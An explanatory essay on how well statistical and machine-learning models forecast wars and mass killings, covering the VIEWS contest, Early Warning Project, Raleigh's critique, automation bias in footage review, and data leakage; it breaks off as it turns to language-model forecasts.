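Some evidence suggests that people don't always defer to automated recommendations. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces the abstract of "Black Box Warfare", in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system. They tended to distrust its recommendations, especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage, and explanations made them less distrustful. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not.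 The evidence of bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks from their own work. That is encouraging for trained investigators, although radiologists have shown automation bias when reading mammograms, which is part of their own work.

None of these experiments tested people verifying war footage. Geolocation is probably fairly resistant to the bias, because the reviewer has to find landmarks in a separate image and they either match or they don't. Recognising a weapon in a blurred clip is more like reading a mammogram. Forecasts are the hardest to protect from it, since an analyst has nothing to check them against until the forecast period ends. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), published in the CIA's journal, warns that AI-generated written assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight, but it does not measure the effect.

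More accurate software could make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more of these errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Reviewers who reject 85 of every 100 flagged clips have constant reminders to be sceptical, but they would have few if the software were right 95% of the time.

The design of the review can counter some of this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels and were less likely to fix mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Rejecting a clip should therefore be as easy as confirming it. Reviewers could record their own judgement before they see the software's score. Investigators could also mix unflagged clips into the queue so that reviewers could not assume every clip was a likely hit, though each added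 clip would take time that reviewers already lack.

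## The case that reliance on these systems does harm

Sceptics question the assumption, shared by both views so far, that a model's output is worth having if people respond to it sensibly. They argue that a system can do harm even when it makes no errors. Officials may pay for forecasts instead of for people who know the country, or treat a warning as a substitute for action. People who filmed a killing may lose their say in how the footage is interpreted.

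### Prediction in place of knowledge

Clionadh Raleigh, who founded and runs ACLED, attacked conflict prediction in the April 2025 issue of ACLED's *The Raleigh Report*. By prediction she means forecasts one, five or even 30 years ahead, often of wars that have not begun. She accepts short-term warning based on patterns in recent events, citing ACLED's own six-month alert system, CAST.

Raleigh's main complaint is that models have displaced knowledge of the conflicts. She writes that nobody has ever predicted anything surprising about a war zone, and that the only new thing in each study is the model. In spring 2025 any casual observer could guess that India and Pakistan would soon fight. She thought no model could improve on that guess, because the date would depend on events inside the two countries, and that planners would learn more from an assessment of where and how India was likely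 to attack. India did strike Pakistan that May, but one correct guess is weak evidence of how often such guesses come true.

Raleigh calls trying to forecast timing "a fool's errand". For close to 30 years, observers predicted that Zimbabwe's president, Robert Mugabe, was about to die or be overthrown. Anyone who forecast his fall every year would have been wrong nearly 30 times before being right. Raleigh traces Mugabe's eventual fall to a poisoned ice cream given to the man who is now president, an event that no dataset organized by country and month would have included.

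She also suspects the motives behind long-range forecasts. If an organisation talks about violence in five or 30 years, nobody asks why it doesn't know what will happen next week. But foreign ministries have to decide where to send resources now and predict how an enemy will react over the next six months to a year.

Raleigh would rather have analysts study how armed groups work: which politicians have links to militias, where the state has troops, and which local leaders might change sides. She thinks small events such as an assassination or a defection can upset a pattern that has held for years, and that it takes local people to explain how. A model that learns from monthly death counts has no information about who defected.

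Raleigh gives no figures for money or staff moved from monitoring to prediction, so the harm is plausible but unmeasured. ACLED also has a stake in the argument, since monitoring is its main work. But forecasting depends on monitoring, so a government that cut monitoring to pay for forecasting would get worse forecasts. VIEWS, for example, uses ACLED's data as an input, according to PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to one of its funders.

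### Models against simple rules and experts

The best reply to Raleigh would be a live test in which models beat a simple benchmark. The VIEWS contest is such a test, and PRIO reported on it partway through, in February 2025. At that point Conflictology, a benchmark supplied by the organisers, was ahead of the entries from all 13 research institutions, both for countries and for small squares of land.

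Conflictology treats each of a place's past 12 monthly death tolls as equally likely to recur. If a country had 40 deaths in each of two months and none in the other ten, the forecast for any coming month is a one-in-six chance of 40 deaths and a five-in-six chance of none.

This result supports Raleigh's view that elaborate models add little to what a well-informed person already knows. But Conflictology cannot warn of a new war, because it puts the risk at zero wherever there have been no conflict deaths for a year. It scores well because most places resemble their recent past. A model could score worse than Conflictology overall and still predict better for countries at peace, where Mueller and Rauh's model ranked risks much better than chance.

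The earlier VIEWS contest gives forecasters a little more support. On the common measures, most entries did worse than a forecast of no change, but PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition* reports that models could learn to predict changes in deaths better than a baseline. It finds the predictable signal at a scale of months and suggests that performance has a ceiling because wars are inherently uncertain. Raleigh accepts warnings at roughly that horizon. Neither contest tested forecasts five or 30 years ahead, so the results don't address her objection to those.

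Raleigh's alternative has been tested less than the models. The OCHA Centre for Humanitarian Data, part of the UN's humanitarian affairs office, reviewed conflict forecasting in 2022 and found that prediction markets and tournaments of human forecasters had beaten purely statistical methods at some tasks, such as predicting elections well in advance. For conflict, most examples of human forecasting came from intelligence agencies and local warning networks, which seldom publish rigorous tests. Raleigh cites no test of ACLED's analysts against a model. She could reply that the contests score forecasts of deaths, while planners want to know where an army will attack and with what.

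### Warnings that nobody acts on

Some critics think the accuracy of forecasts matters less than what happens after a warning. NYU's Center on International Cooperation argues that even good early warning systems rarely lead to timely political action. Existing crises take up officials' attention, mandates are unclear, and no one has agreed what level of risk should set off a response. Sometimes nobody nearby has the staff or money to act. Officials also tend not to believe in a threat until violence disrupts programmes they already run, and by then it is too late to prevent it.

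If that is right, improving the models does not fix the main problem. In the worked example, acting on every alarm prevented 10 wars. If governments acted on only one alarm in 20, they would prevent half a war on average. A model that caught all 50 onsets instead of 40 would raise that average to about 0.6, while acting on one alarm in ten with the old model would raise it to one.

The two faults are connected, however. The Center observes that officials typically demand more data and certainty before acting, and a precision of 7% gives them a good reason to wait. It also concedes that warning systems often miss the underlying causes of violence and come into use too late. In its blog post, the Center still asks for better tools, along with agreed thresholds, flexible funding over several years, and support for the town councils and peace committees that often notice trouble first.

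Aid agencies can shorten the delay after a warning by agreeing in advance when to release money. In the Philippines, the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, agreed to do so if a model gave more than a 50% chance that a typhoon would damage 80,000 houses in a given area, so nobody has to debate the decision as the storm approaches. But automatic payments require a very good model, and OCHA's Centre for Humanitarian Data found "insufficient justification" for relying on conflict models alone to trigger aid. The models were poor at forecasting new wars, and their predictions depended mostly on past conflict.

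Conflict models also forecast the wrong thing for planning aid. A typhoon model can estimate how many houses will be wrecked, but some conflict models forecast whether at least one person will die in a country in a month, and an agency can't work out from that how many people will need food or where. The review was written in 2022, and Håvard Hegre, who leads VIEWS, was one of its reviewers.

Several aid organisations have concluded that conflict needs a more flexible method than automatic triggers. The Start Fund, an emergency fund for aid agencies, avoids such triggers, according to ReliefWeb. It relies on experts to agree on the risk in each case and lets agencies return unspent money if the crisis never comes. Start Network's *Anticipating Conflict*, a review of the fund's record, argues that this approach suits crises that do not develop in a straight line. *Twelve ways to take anticipatory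 action to scale* (2025), by the London think tank ODI, also argues that a single set of national triggers is incompatible with the flexibility that conflicts demand.

Evidence that conflict forecasts change decisions is scarce even for VIEWS, the best-known system. The Complex Risk Analytics Fund, which pays for part of VIEWS, asked PRIO for at least three cases in which its data had led to a decision with measurable results. PRIO offered four for 2025. One was a scheme, not yet launched, with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization to finance early action against hunger. Another was a forecasting contest run by Canada's defence department, and the other two were proposals still waiting for funding or a pilot.

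PRIO knows that the British, German and Canadian governments use its forecasts in planning, but because of political sensitivities, it has "no means to know exactly" what part the forecasts play. This secrecy could hide successes as well as failures, but it means outsiders cannot check whether the forecasts have prevented anything.

### Akobo, May 2024

The best documented case of a model's warning leading to action comes from Akobo County in South Sudan, where tensions between communities had repeatedly driven people from their homes. Danish Refugee Council's *Anticipatory Action for conflict-induced displacement in South Sudan* (2025) describes how the Council's model forecast in mid-May 2024 that 1,500 people would flee over the next three months. The forecast crossed a threshold the Council had set beforehand, so the Council paid for talks between the communities to reduce the tension.

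According to ACLED's *Helping the Danish Refugee Council anticipate and prevent forced displacement*, the response prevented 2,800 displacements and saved €6.60 for every €1 spent. The model runs on ACLED's data, so Raleigh's organisation is promoting a machine forecast. This is consistent with her position, since she accepts three-month warnings in places with known tensions.

The figure of 2,800 should be treated with caution because it is nearly twice the 1,500 people the model expected to flee. The funder's reporting form, which PRIO's report reproduces, uses the Akobo case as a sample answer and describes the figure as 2,800 fewer displaced people than in neighbouring areas. Either the forecast was far too low, the neighbouring areas were a poor guide to what would have happened in Akobo, or the two figures cover different periods. If the talks prevented only the 1,500 forecast displacements,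 and savings are proportional to the number of displacements prevented, the return would still be about €3.50 per euro.

*Lessons learned* (Easton-Calabria, 2024) used qualitative research to evaluate the pilot and another in Burkina Faso. Such research is better at tracing how a decision was made than at estimating how many people would otherwise have fled. Local staff knew the area's history and might have called the same talks without a model.

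The Akobo case does suggest how to avoid the problems that the UN review and the New York researchers identified. The model forecast displacement, which an aid agency can plan for, and the Council had already chosen the threshold. Anticipation Hub's *From signals to systems* similarly argues that displacement models need not predict entirely new crises, because they can find places where known causes of flight are getting worse, and that the persistent gap is in agreeing on actions and funding beforehand. According to Anticipation Hub's *Scaling Anticipatory Humanitarian Action for Displacement (AHEAD)*, the Council is extending the approach to seven countries, including Myanmar and Yemen, in a programme that runs to the end of 2027.

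Talks between neighbours have limits when the threat is an army. On 6 March 2026 South Sudan's army gave people in Akobo 72 hours to leave before an offensive. The Norwegian Refugee Council's *Escalating Crisis in Akobo County* (2026) gives a preliminary estimate that more than 200,000 people fled the town and its surroundings in the next three days. Aid workers withdrew too. A perfect forecast of the order might have let agencies move supplies earlier, but they would still have had no power to stop it.

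### Who gets to verify the footage

For photographs and video, the sceptical argument concerns power more than accuracy. Hamilton and Okeowo (2025), in *Digital Evidence*, describe how Syrians began filming atrocities on their phones in 2011, when their government kept foreign reporters out. This let people suffering the violence record it themselves. Professionals then developed protocols so that such footage would satisfy international courts. Hamilton and Okeowo argue that, in the process, expertise and the power to verify moved towards institutions in the Global North (the world's richer countries).

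Hamilton and Okeowo begin their case for reversing this with the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar. In 2017, videos of soldiers burning Rohingya villages spread on social media, but the platforms were likely to delete them as too graphic. WITNESS, a human rights group that specialises in video, helped the news site Rohingya Vision set up the Rohingya Genocide Archive and trained members of the community to run it.

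The archivists' local knowledge made the archive more accurate. Alel Chaung and Aley Chaung are separate groups of villages, but an outsider might have taken the names for two spellings of one place. The usual method of matching footage to online maps often failed because the army had bulldozed some villages and built bases on the land, and Google Maps showed the government's place names instead of the Rohingya ones. Even archivists born in these villages struggled to find them on a digital map. People who remembered where the villages had stood eventually went there and sent back coordinates, which took a lot of time.

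The other case is Nigeria's #EndSARS movement of 2020, which demanded that the government disband the Special Anti-Robbery Squad, a notoriously violent police unit. On 20 October soldiers fired on unarmed protesters at the Lekki Toll Gate in Lagos. Catherine Obianuju, a musician known as DJ Switch, broadcast the shooting live on Instagram. The army at first denied being there, and the government kept campaigning against the footage long after the army admitted its presence. Activists had good evidence but lacked the skills to defend it against official denials.

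CNN published an investigation on 18 November that corroborated the protesters' videos. CNN found that soldiers had fired live ammunition into the crowd, and linked bullet casings at the scene to weapons that the Nigerian military commonly used. Many activists felt vindicated. Hamilton and Okeowo also saw the episode as evidence that only a few institutions, rich and mostly foreign, could do this work.

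The Lagos case can also be used to defend professional verification. The activists welcomed CNN's work, and one of them, Rinu Oduala, told Hamilton and Okeowo that she wished the movement had worked more closely with international fact-checkers. Outside investigators have no obvious stake in a local dispute, so a government finds it harder to dismiss them as partisans. In Myanmar, too, a foreign organisation supplied the training and tools. Hamilton and Okeowo accept much of this argument and support professional standards for courts, but they object to making those standards the only test of truth.

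Their cases are also weak evidence about machine learning, since neither depended on it. The warning about software is an extrapolation: if experts in rich countries build the tools for detecting AI-made fakes, communities that film abuses may again have to wait for someone else to vouch for them. The protesters in Lagos waited 29 days for CNN, and an incident that no large newsroom investigates might never be verified.

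Hamilton and Okeowo propose a mostly inexpensive remedy. They found that most communities lack basic training, in languages they speak, in techniques such as reverse image search. Some communities told WITNESS that elaborate AI-made reconstructions would only make people more suspicious of their evidence.

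## Whether models can warn of wars that have not begun

Acting early is worthwhile only if a model can identify peaceful countries that will soon be at war. Raleigh doubts that any model can. Researchers can test this by scoring a model's past forecasts for peaceful countries separately from those for countries already at war, and the two scores differ widely.

### From incident reports to a forecast

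A statistical forecaster starts with UCDP's monthly death counts, with a zero wherever UCDP recorded none. The software uses these counts to calculate measures of recent violence, such as deaths in each of the past few months (lagged deaths), time since the last death, and deaths in neighbouring places. Mueller and Rauh use only three such measures: the number of months since the last battle death, since the last month with at least 50 deaths, and since the last month with at least 500.

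Structural indicators, such as infant mortality, population and type of government, describe how vulnerable a country is. They barely change from month to month, so they help identify which countries are at risk but are little help in predicting when conflict will begin. News, by contrast, changes daily. Mueller and Rauh collected over four million articles from three newspapers and two news services and ran them through a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to appear together. Nobody chose the 30 topics beforehand. One contains words about killings and explosions, another words about exports and tariffs. For each country and month, the forecaster receives each topic's share of the coverage, plus a running total in which each month counts for 80% as much as the month after it.

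In training, the software pairs each month's inputs with what happened later, and a forecast further ahead needs a longer gap between the two. Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025), in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, forecast a year of deaths for 13,110 squares in Africa and the Middle East, and trained a separate model for each horizon from three to 14 months. The longer the horizon, the earlier the training inputs had to end. To forecast December 2018 from data that ended in October 2017, the model could train only on inputs up to August 2016, the last month whose outcome 14 months later was already known.

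Mittermaier and colleagues use two sets of decision trees. One set estimates the chance that anybody will die in a given map square and month. The other is trained only on squares and months with deaths, and estimates how many people will die if anybody does. If the chance is 8%, the software draws 80 of its 1,000 simulated tolls from the second set and fills in the other 920 with zeros. The researchers make the two estimates separately partly because the causes of an outbreak of violence may differ from the causes of a high death toll.

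### The conflict trap

In Mueller and Rauh's data, a country where the killing has just stopped has a nearly 40% risk that it will start again. The monthly risk falls to about 0.5% after two years of calm and about 0.2% after ten. Researchers call this pattern the conflict trap. Almost 90% of onsets come within two years of earlier violence, so only a little over 200 of the 2,112 onsets in the data followed a longer peace.

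The threshold accounts for part of this. Because one death counts as an onset, a war that pauses for a month and resumes adds an onset to the data, and a model can forecast it just from the fact that people were dying recently. The AUC of Mueller and Rauh's model, split by the inputs it used, shows how much of its overall success comes from such cases:

| Inputs | All countries | No battle deaths for ten years |
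|---|---|---|
| Conflict history | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| News | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Across all countries, a model that uses three measures of past violence predicts conflict as well as one that also uses four million news articles. In the hard cases, the history model is not reliably better than chance (the 95% confidence interval for its AUC is 0.44 to 0.63), and all of the combined model's skill comes from the news. The news model predicts better than the history model once a country has been at peace for about 30 months.

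In the month before a hard-case onset, terrorism takes up almost twice as much of the news coverage as in an ordinary peaceful month, while coverage of trade, the economy and transport shrinks. Both changes help to forecast war. Stories about peace agreements are also associated with higher risk, probably because countries sign such agreements after serious wars. Mueller and Rauh tried adding data on political institutions, wars in neighbouring countries, child mortality and the prices of 60 commodities, but none of these consistently improved the forecast.

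Even with an AUC of 0.79, few of the model's alarms would be correct, because onsets are so rare. On a typical curve with that AUC, a cutoff that catches 60% of onsets also flags about 20% of peaceful months. Out of 100,000 months in countries with ten years of peace, about 200 end in an onset. The model would catch 120 of them and raise 19,960 false alarms, so about one alarm in 167 would be correct. A stricter cutoff that flags 5% of peaceful months would catch about 30% of onsets, and about one alarm in 84 (1.2%) would be correct. That is six times better than picking countries at random, but well below the 4% risk at which Mueller and Rauh's cost figures justify intervening.

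These figures are averages over all the alarms, and precision would be higher for the highest-ranked countries. Mueller and Rauh report that their rule would have led to hundreds of interventions ahead of outbreaks in countries with no recent conflict. They also find that the model has an AUC of 0.73 on hard cases when it forecasts a year ahead. An outbreak is more likely within a year than within a month, so precision would also be higher for yearly forecasts.

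The model gave no warning, for example, before UCDP recorded armed conflict in Belarus in August 2020. Its risk estimate rose sharply afterward because the country then had a recent history of violence.

### How the VIEWS contest scored forecasts

In the 2023/24 VIEWS contest, 13 teams submitted 24 sets of forecasts for deaths in state-based conflict, in which at least one side is a government. They had data up to April 2024 and forecast each month from July 2024 to June 2025. They also made forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023, using only the data that would have been available at the time, because a single year gives too few cases to judge a model.

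The main measure was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which expresses in deaths how far a forecast was from the truth. It is the average distance between the simulated tolls and the real toll, minus half the average distance between pairs of simulated tolls. The subtraction rewards forecasters for admitting uncertainty. Without it, their best strategy would be to submit the same number 1,000 times. A perfect forecast scores zero, and higher scores are worse.

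Hegre and colleagues illustrate the score, where lower is better, with two months, one with no deaths and one with 101. One model gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 101 deaths in both months. It scores 1 in the quiet month and 82 in the violent one, an average of 41. Another model gives a 50% chance of no deaths and a 50% chance of 120 deaths, and scores 30 in both months. The second model has the better average because it gave heavy violence a higher probability.

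In a peaceful country, though, knowing the risk of war barely improves a forecaster's CRPS. Suppose the true risk is a 1% chance of 120 deaths. A forecaster who always predicts peace will score 1.2 on average, and one who knows the risk exactly will score 1.188, which is only 1% better. One of the contest's secondary measures, an adjusted log score, is based on how much probability a forecast gave to the range of tolls that contains the real one. On that measure, the forecaster who knows the risk does about 18% better. Measured skill at forecasting new wars therefore depends heavily on the choice of score.

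Two teams from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology built their forecasts from each country's own past death tolls. Hegre and colleagues note in the contest's preprint that one of these models cannot by construction predict an outbreak and that the other cannot predict any change in trend. They list simplicity and transparency among the merits of both.

### How the models did

Conflictology, the benchmark that repeats a place's past 12 monthly tolls, led both rankings in February 2025. In the final ranking for small squares, which covered all 12 months, the tree models of Mittermaier and colleagues came first among the contest entries. This does not show that they overtook Conflictology, which was not an entry. At the country level, PRIO reported in February that the closest challengers were an observed Markov model, which estimates how countries move between states of conflict, and a Bayesian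 regression. Neither is a large neural network like those some other teams entered.

The results for earlier years are more detailed. The table gives the average CRPS per square and month for a forecast of no deaths anywhere, for Conflictology, and for the main version of Mittermaier and colleagues' model:

| Test year | Always peace | Conflictology | Tree model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.144 | 0.192 | 0.130 |
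| 2019 | 0.115 | 0.118 | 0.101 |
| 2020 | 0.132 | 0.128 | 0.118 |
| 2021 | 0.940 | 0.930 | 0.925 |
| 2022 | 1.138 | 1.142 | 1.127 |
| 2023 | 0.224 | 0.524 | 0.215 |

The tree model did best every year, but it beat the forecast of universal peace by only 1% to 12%. Conflictology did worse than universal peace in four of the six years. Its worst year was 2023, which it forecast from data ending in October 2022. The most likely reason is Ethiopia, where the war in Tigray was at its height that month. A peace agreement followed within days, so Conflictology kept forecasting a war that had stopped.

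A simulation by Mittermaier and colleagues suggested that these small gaps reflect sizeable differences in forecast quality, because so many squares are always at zero. The log score supports this, with their model beating a forecast of universal peace by 26% to 31% in every test year. In country-by-country comparisons, their model did clearly better wherever there was any violence during the year. In countries with none, the simple benchmarks did better, because any warning worsens the score when nothing happens.

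Like other systems, the model is better at predicting where people will die than when. In one grid square in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, more than 99% of its simulated death tolls were zero, but serious violence followed. Its false alarms cluster around active wars because it assigns a higher risk to all the squares near the fighting, and people die in only some of them.

Combining forecasts helps more reliably than refining any single forecast. PRIO reports that an aggregate of all the entries in the earlier contest did significantly better than the average entry.

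### Newer models

Several teams have since tried to improve on VIEWS by using fewer inputs. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) presents HydraNet, a neural network that learns only from where and when past violence occurred, with no political or economic data. It scored higher than VIEWS on average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall, for all three types of violence that UCDP records. The comparison used VIEWS results from 2020 and left out the Middle East. This result, along with Mueller and Rauh's finding that extra variables gained them nothing, suggests that structural indicators add little to a forecast that already uses good data on past violence.

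In a country that has had no violence, however, a model whose only input is past violence can draw only on violence across the border. Its gains must therefore come mostly from places that are already dangerous. The same is true of ShapeFinder, the model in *The geometry of conflict*, which matches the recent pattern of deaths across squares and months to similar patterns in the past. The paper criticizes the VIEWS map of the Kenya–Somalia border for looking like a blurred copy of the previous year's deaths. ShapeFinder's map was sharper, but it also forecast the course of an existing conflict.

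*Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) tests a new model against past VIEWS forecasts for August 2024 to July 2025. In that year 77 countries, or 40%, had at least one death from conflict. Ukraine had 57,166, more than the next four countries combined (Israel and Palestine, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Sudan and Russia). All of these wars were under way when the test began, so on any measure that counts errors in deaths, a model's result depends mainly on how well it predicted the course of a few of them.

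### The Early Warning Project's record

The Early Warning Project forecasts the start of new mass killings, which it defines as armed groups deliberately killing at least 1,000 civilians in their own country within a year for belonging to a particular group. It uses logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. The model learns from data on about 30 risk factors in about 160 countries since 1945 and keeps the factors that predict best. Past mass killing, a large population, high infant mortality and ethnic division are among the strongest predictors.

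The Early Warning Project's *Accuracy of Our Forecasting Model* reports errors more frankly than most forecasters do. In 2020 the project worked out what the model it was then using would have forecast for each year since 1994, training it each time on earlier data. For 21 of the 33 new mass killings in that period (64%), the model would have ranked the country among the 30 most at risk in the two years beforehand. Thirty countries picked at random would have included about 19% of the cases. The model's AUC was 0.85.

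The 64% is based on only 33 cases, so the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a little under half to nearly four-fifths. Three of the 12 misses, Somalia in 2007 and Syria in 2011 and 2012, happened because the project lacked the data to make any forecast. Countries close to collapse may well be the ones whose statistics go missing, in which case more forecasts will be unavailable when they are most needed.

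When every country with an estimated risk of 4% or more counted as an alarm, the model caught 71% of the mass killings but raised about 20 false alarms for each one it caught, a precision of about 5%. No cutoff produced more correct alarms than false ones. The project scores a warning that comes a year too early as a mistake, so users may find the model better than its scores. High-risk periods typically lasted about five years, and some ended without a mass killing. Sierra Leone's estimated risk was above 10% from 1994 to 2003 and reached 25%, but no new mass killing began there.

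The project's model is also not a test of whether machine learning can warn of wars that have not begun. Of the 33 new mass killings, 55% began in a country where another was already under way, as when the Taliban began killing political opponents in Afghanistan in 1996. Only about 15 began in countries with none under way, and some of those countries were already at war.

The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing*, published in December 2025, lists Burma, Chad, Sudan, India and Burkina Faso at the top. India ranks highest among countries without a current mass killing. The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities* reports that the project put India's risk at 7.5% by the end of 2026. Even there, the project thought it more than 92% likely that no new mass killing would begin. At a precision of about 5%, a new mass killing should begin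 in one or two countries on a list of 30, and nobody can tell beforehand which.

### Ukraine, Sudan, Gaza and Iran

None of the four largest recent shocks was a hard case in Mueller and Rauh's sense. People had been dying in eastern Ukraine since 2014, in Darfur for much longer, and in Israel and Gaza in repeated rounds of fighting. Iran had fought a 12-day war with Israel and the United States in June 2025. A system that forecasts whether anybody will die from conflict would have put the risk in all four places at close to certainty. That forecast would have been correct but useless, because a useful warning would have had to predict that the violence was about to become many times worse.

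Data on past deaths could hardly have warned of the invasion of Ukraine. Conflictology, run in January 2022, would have based its forecast only on the small monthly death tolls of 2021. In the weeks before the invasion, Russia had well over 100,000 troops near the border and American officials were saying publicly that an attack was coming. Neither fact appears in data on deaths and national statistics. Data on news topics might have reflected them as part of a general increase in military coverage. People with better information were also divided, and several European governments doubted the American warnings.

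The wars in Sudan and Gaza both began in 2023, one of the years on which Mittermaier and colleagues tested their model. Using data up to October 2022, the model did 4% better than a forecast of no conflict deaths anywhere in Africa or the Middle East. That figure covers every war in the two regions, not just the new ones, but a model that had assigned a substantial probability to large death tolls in Khartoum or Gaza would have beaten the no-deaths forecast by more.

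PRIO credits VIEWS with identifying six of the ten deadliest countries in 2023 and seven of the ten in 2024. This is weak evidence of foresight, since the deadliest wars usually last for years and much of one year's list carries over to the next. The right comparison is with a forecast that repeats the previous year's list.

The war in Iran is the clearest test, because two systems published forecasts shortly before it. VIEWS's forecast of the ten deadliest countries in 2026 did not include Iran. It put Burkina Faso tenth with 1,200 deaths, so its forecast for Iran must have been about 1,200 or fewer for the whole year. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and more than 1,000 people died there in the first week, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Iran* (2026).

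The Early Warning Project ranked Iran 15th. Its definition of mass killing excludes the war because foreign armies did the attacking, so the ranking was not a forecast of the war. But the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect reports mass killings of peaceful protesters by the Iranian authorities, the kind of event the list is meant to anticipate. If the project counts these as a new onset of mass killing, Iran will be one of its successes.

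Human analysts saw the war as possible. Before it began, ACLED published an assessment of how far Washington might go, from repeated strikes to a longer campaign. ACLED judged that there was little political appetite for a war to change the regime, and warned that President Trump's decision-making made American behaviour hard to predict. The offensive later reached more than 20 of Iran's 31 provinces. Raleigh could fairly say that a planner would have learned more from the assessment than from the VIEWS list. It did not predict when the attack would come, but she had never claimed that analysts could do that.

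### Leakage

Part of the published evidence for these models is unreliable because of data leakage, which happens when information from the test cases gets into training. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined studies of civil war prediction in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023). Several had found that complex machine learning models did much better than logistic regression, but all of these contained leakage. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected it, the complex models did not do meaningfully better.

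Leakage can occur when researchers estimate missing statistics, as they do for many poor countries that publish few figures. If they calculate the estimates from the whole dataset, including the test years and the record of which countries went to war, the estimates contain information about the wars the model is supposed to predict. The model learns to use that information, so it does better on the test than it could when forecasting future wars.

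A milder form of leakage comes from choosing a model's settings using the test results. According to Hegre and colleagues, one of the Karlsruhe entries used the amount of each country's history that minimised its CRPS on the test set. That would make its results for earlier years look better than they should, but could not do the same for its forecasts from July 2024 onwards, because nobody knew those outcomes yet. The Early Warning Project's retrospective test has a subtler weakness. The project trained its model only on years before the ones being forecast, but people who already knew about Rwanda and Darfur chose the 30 candidate risk factors.

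Mittermaier and colleagues took more care to keep later information out of their forecasts. They fixed their model's settings using data up to October 2017, before the first test year, and left the same two-month gap between data and forecast that a live system faces. Only live forecasting guarantees that no later information is used, so the contest's last 12 months, which were forecast live, are stronger evidence than their small number suggests.

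### Gaps and disagreements in event data

A forecast can also be right according to one database and wrong according to the other, because only ACLED records clashes in which nobody died. If a country had a dozen nonfatal clashes in March and its first killing in June, a February forecast of conflict in March would be correct by ACLED's record and wrong by UCDP's. VIEWS uses ACLED's data as one of its inputs but is scored against UCDP's. It may therefore sensibly learn to treat nonfatal clashes as early signs of killing, but forecasting the clashes themselves does not improve its score.

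The two databases may also record different death tolls for the same killing. This matters little for Mueller and Rauh, who forecast whether there will be any deaths, but it could change which model wins the VIEWS contest, which scores forecasts of the number of deaths.

According to Mittermaier and colleagues, research has found that recorded events are reasonably accurate in location and number of deaths, at least for forecasts by month and 55 km square. Unrecorded deaths are a bigger problem, especially in the hard cases. Mueller and Rauh's test of ten years without a battle death works only if no death was missed. If the press overlooked a single killing in 2012, a country with a violent recent past would appear peaceful in the data, and an outbreak in 2018 would look like a surprise. The model's inputs have the same weakness, because it forecasts from topics in newspapers, which are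 also the main source of the event data used to check its forecasts. The model may partly be learning how foreign editors behave as they become interested in a country. If they ignore a country, the model could fail to warn of a war there and the event data could fail to record it.

### A test that would settle it

In the contests so far, forecasters have predicted how many people will die, mostly in wars that already exist. A test of the disputed claim that models can warn of wars that have not begun would cover only countries with no recorded conflict deaths for ten years. Every forecaster would estimate the chance that violence begins there within the next 12 months. With a 12-month window, an alarm that comes a few months early still counts as correct. Ukraine and Sudan were already at war when the violence there escalated, so escalation, such as a tenfold rise in deaths, would need a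 separate test.

The forecasters should include simple rules and people as well as models. One rule would give every country the average risk for its number of years at peace. ACLED's analysts, or others who know the countries, would give a percentage risk for each country on the same list, on the same day, before seeing any model's figures. This would test Raleigh's claim that models add nothing to informed judgement. She would be right if the models predicted no more onsets than the analysts for the same number of alarms, and if averaging the models' and analysts' forecasts did no better than using the analysts' alone.

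The organisers would publish all forecasts before the year began, which rules out leakage. They would score them against both UCDP and ACLED, using a measure such as the log score, which rewards forecasters for recognising small risks. They should also report precision and recall for a fixed number of alarms, because a foreign ministry has a limited number of people to send.

The main obstacle to testing these models is the time it takes to observe enough onsets. If 100 countries qualify and each has a monthly risk of 0.2%, there will be two or three onsets a year. A model that flagged ten countries a year and caught half of the onsets would be right about one flagged country in eight, far better than the estimates above. But one year of results would be too little to distinguish skill from luck. After ten years there would be about 24 onsets, and an observed recall of 60% would still have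 a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way.

Organisers could get an answer sooner by running the same test on districts instead of countries. This would supply many more cases, though a first killing in one district of a country at war is easier to foresee. They could also test forecasts of past years, using copies of the databases and newspapers as they stood at the time. That would work for statistical models but not for analysts, who remember what happened, and language models may have the same problem because their training text may include the outcome. Canada's defence department is running a live contest, with VIEWS as a technical partner, and PRIO says that entries must include machine-generated explanations of their forecasts, which an analyst could check against her knowledge of the country. But entrants must forecast numbers of deaths, as in the VIEWS contest,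 so overall scores will again depend mostly on wars that have already begun.

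## Whether language models forecast conflict any better

The forecasting systems described so far use death counts, national statistics and the topics of news stories. None of them could interpret a report that Russian troops were massing on Ukraine's border. A large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, might be able to. It is trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word, and it can answer questions in ordinary language.

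### What goes into the prompt

The simplest way to get a forecast is to give the model only a country and a period, such as Somalia in March 2025. The forecast then depends on what the model learned from its training text, which ends at a date called the training cutoff. Software can also search for recent news and add it to the prompt, or add figures from an event database, such as ACLED's recent monthly incident counts.

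*Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues, 2025) compares forecasts that language models made from memory with forecasts that also used a summary of three months' news and 12 weekly death counts. The extra material cut GPT-4's average error in forecasting a month's deaths from 176 to 97 in Iran, but raised it from 326 to 363 in Somalia. The paper also reports a large improvement for Israel, but that result is doubtful because the tables give identical scores for GPT-4 with the extra material and for a weaker model, Llama-2, without it.

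### A test in 22 countries

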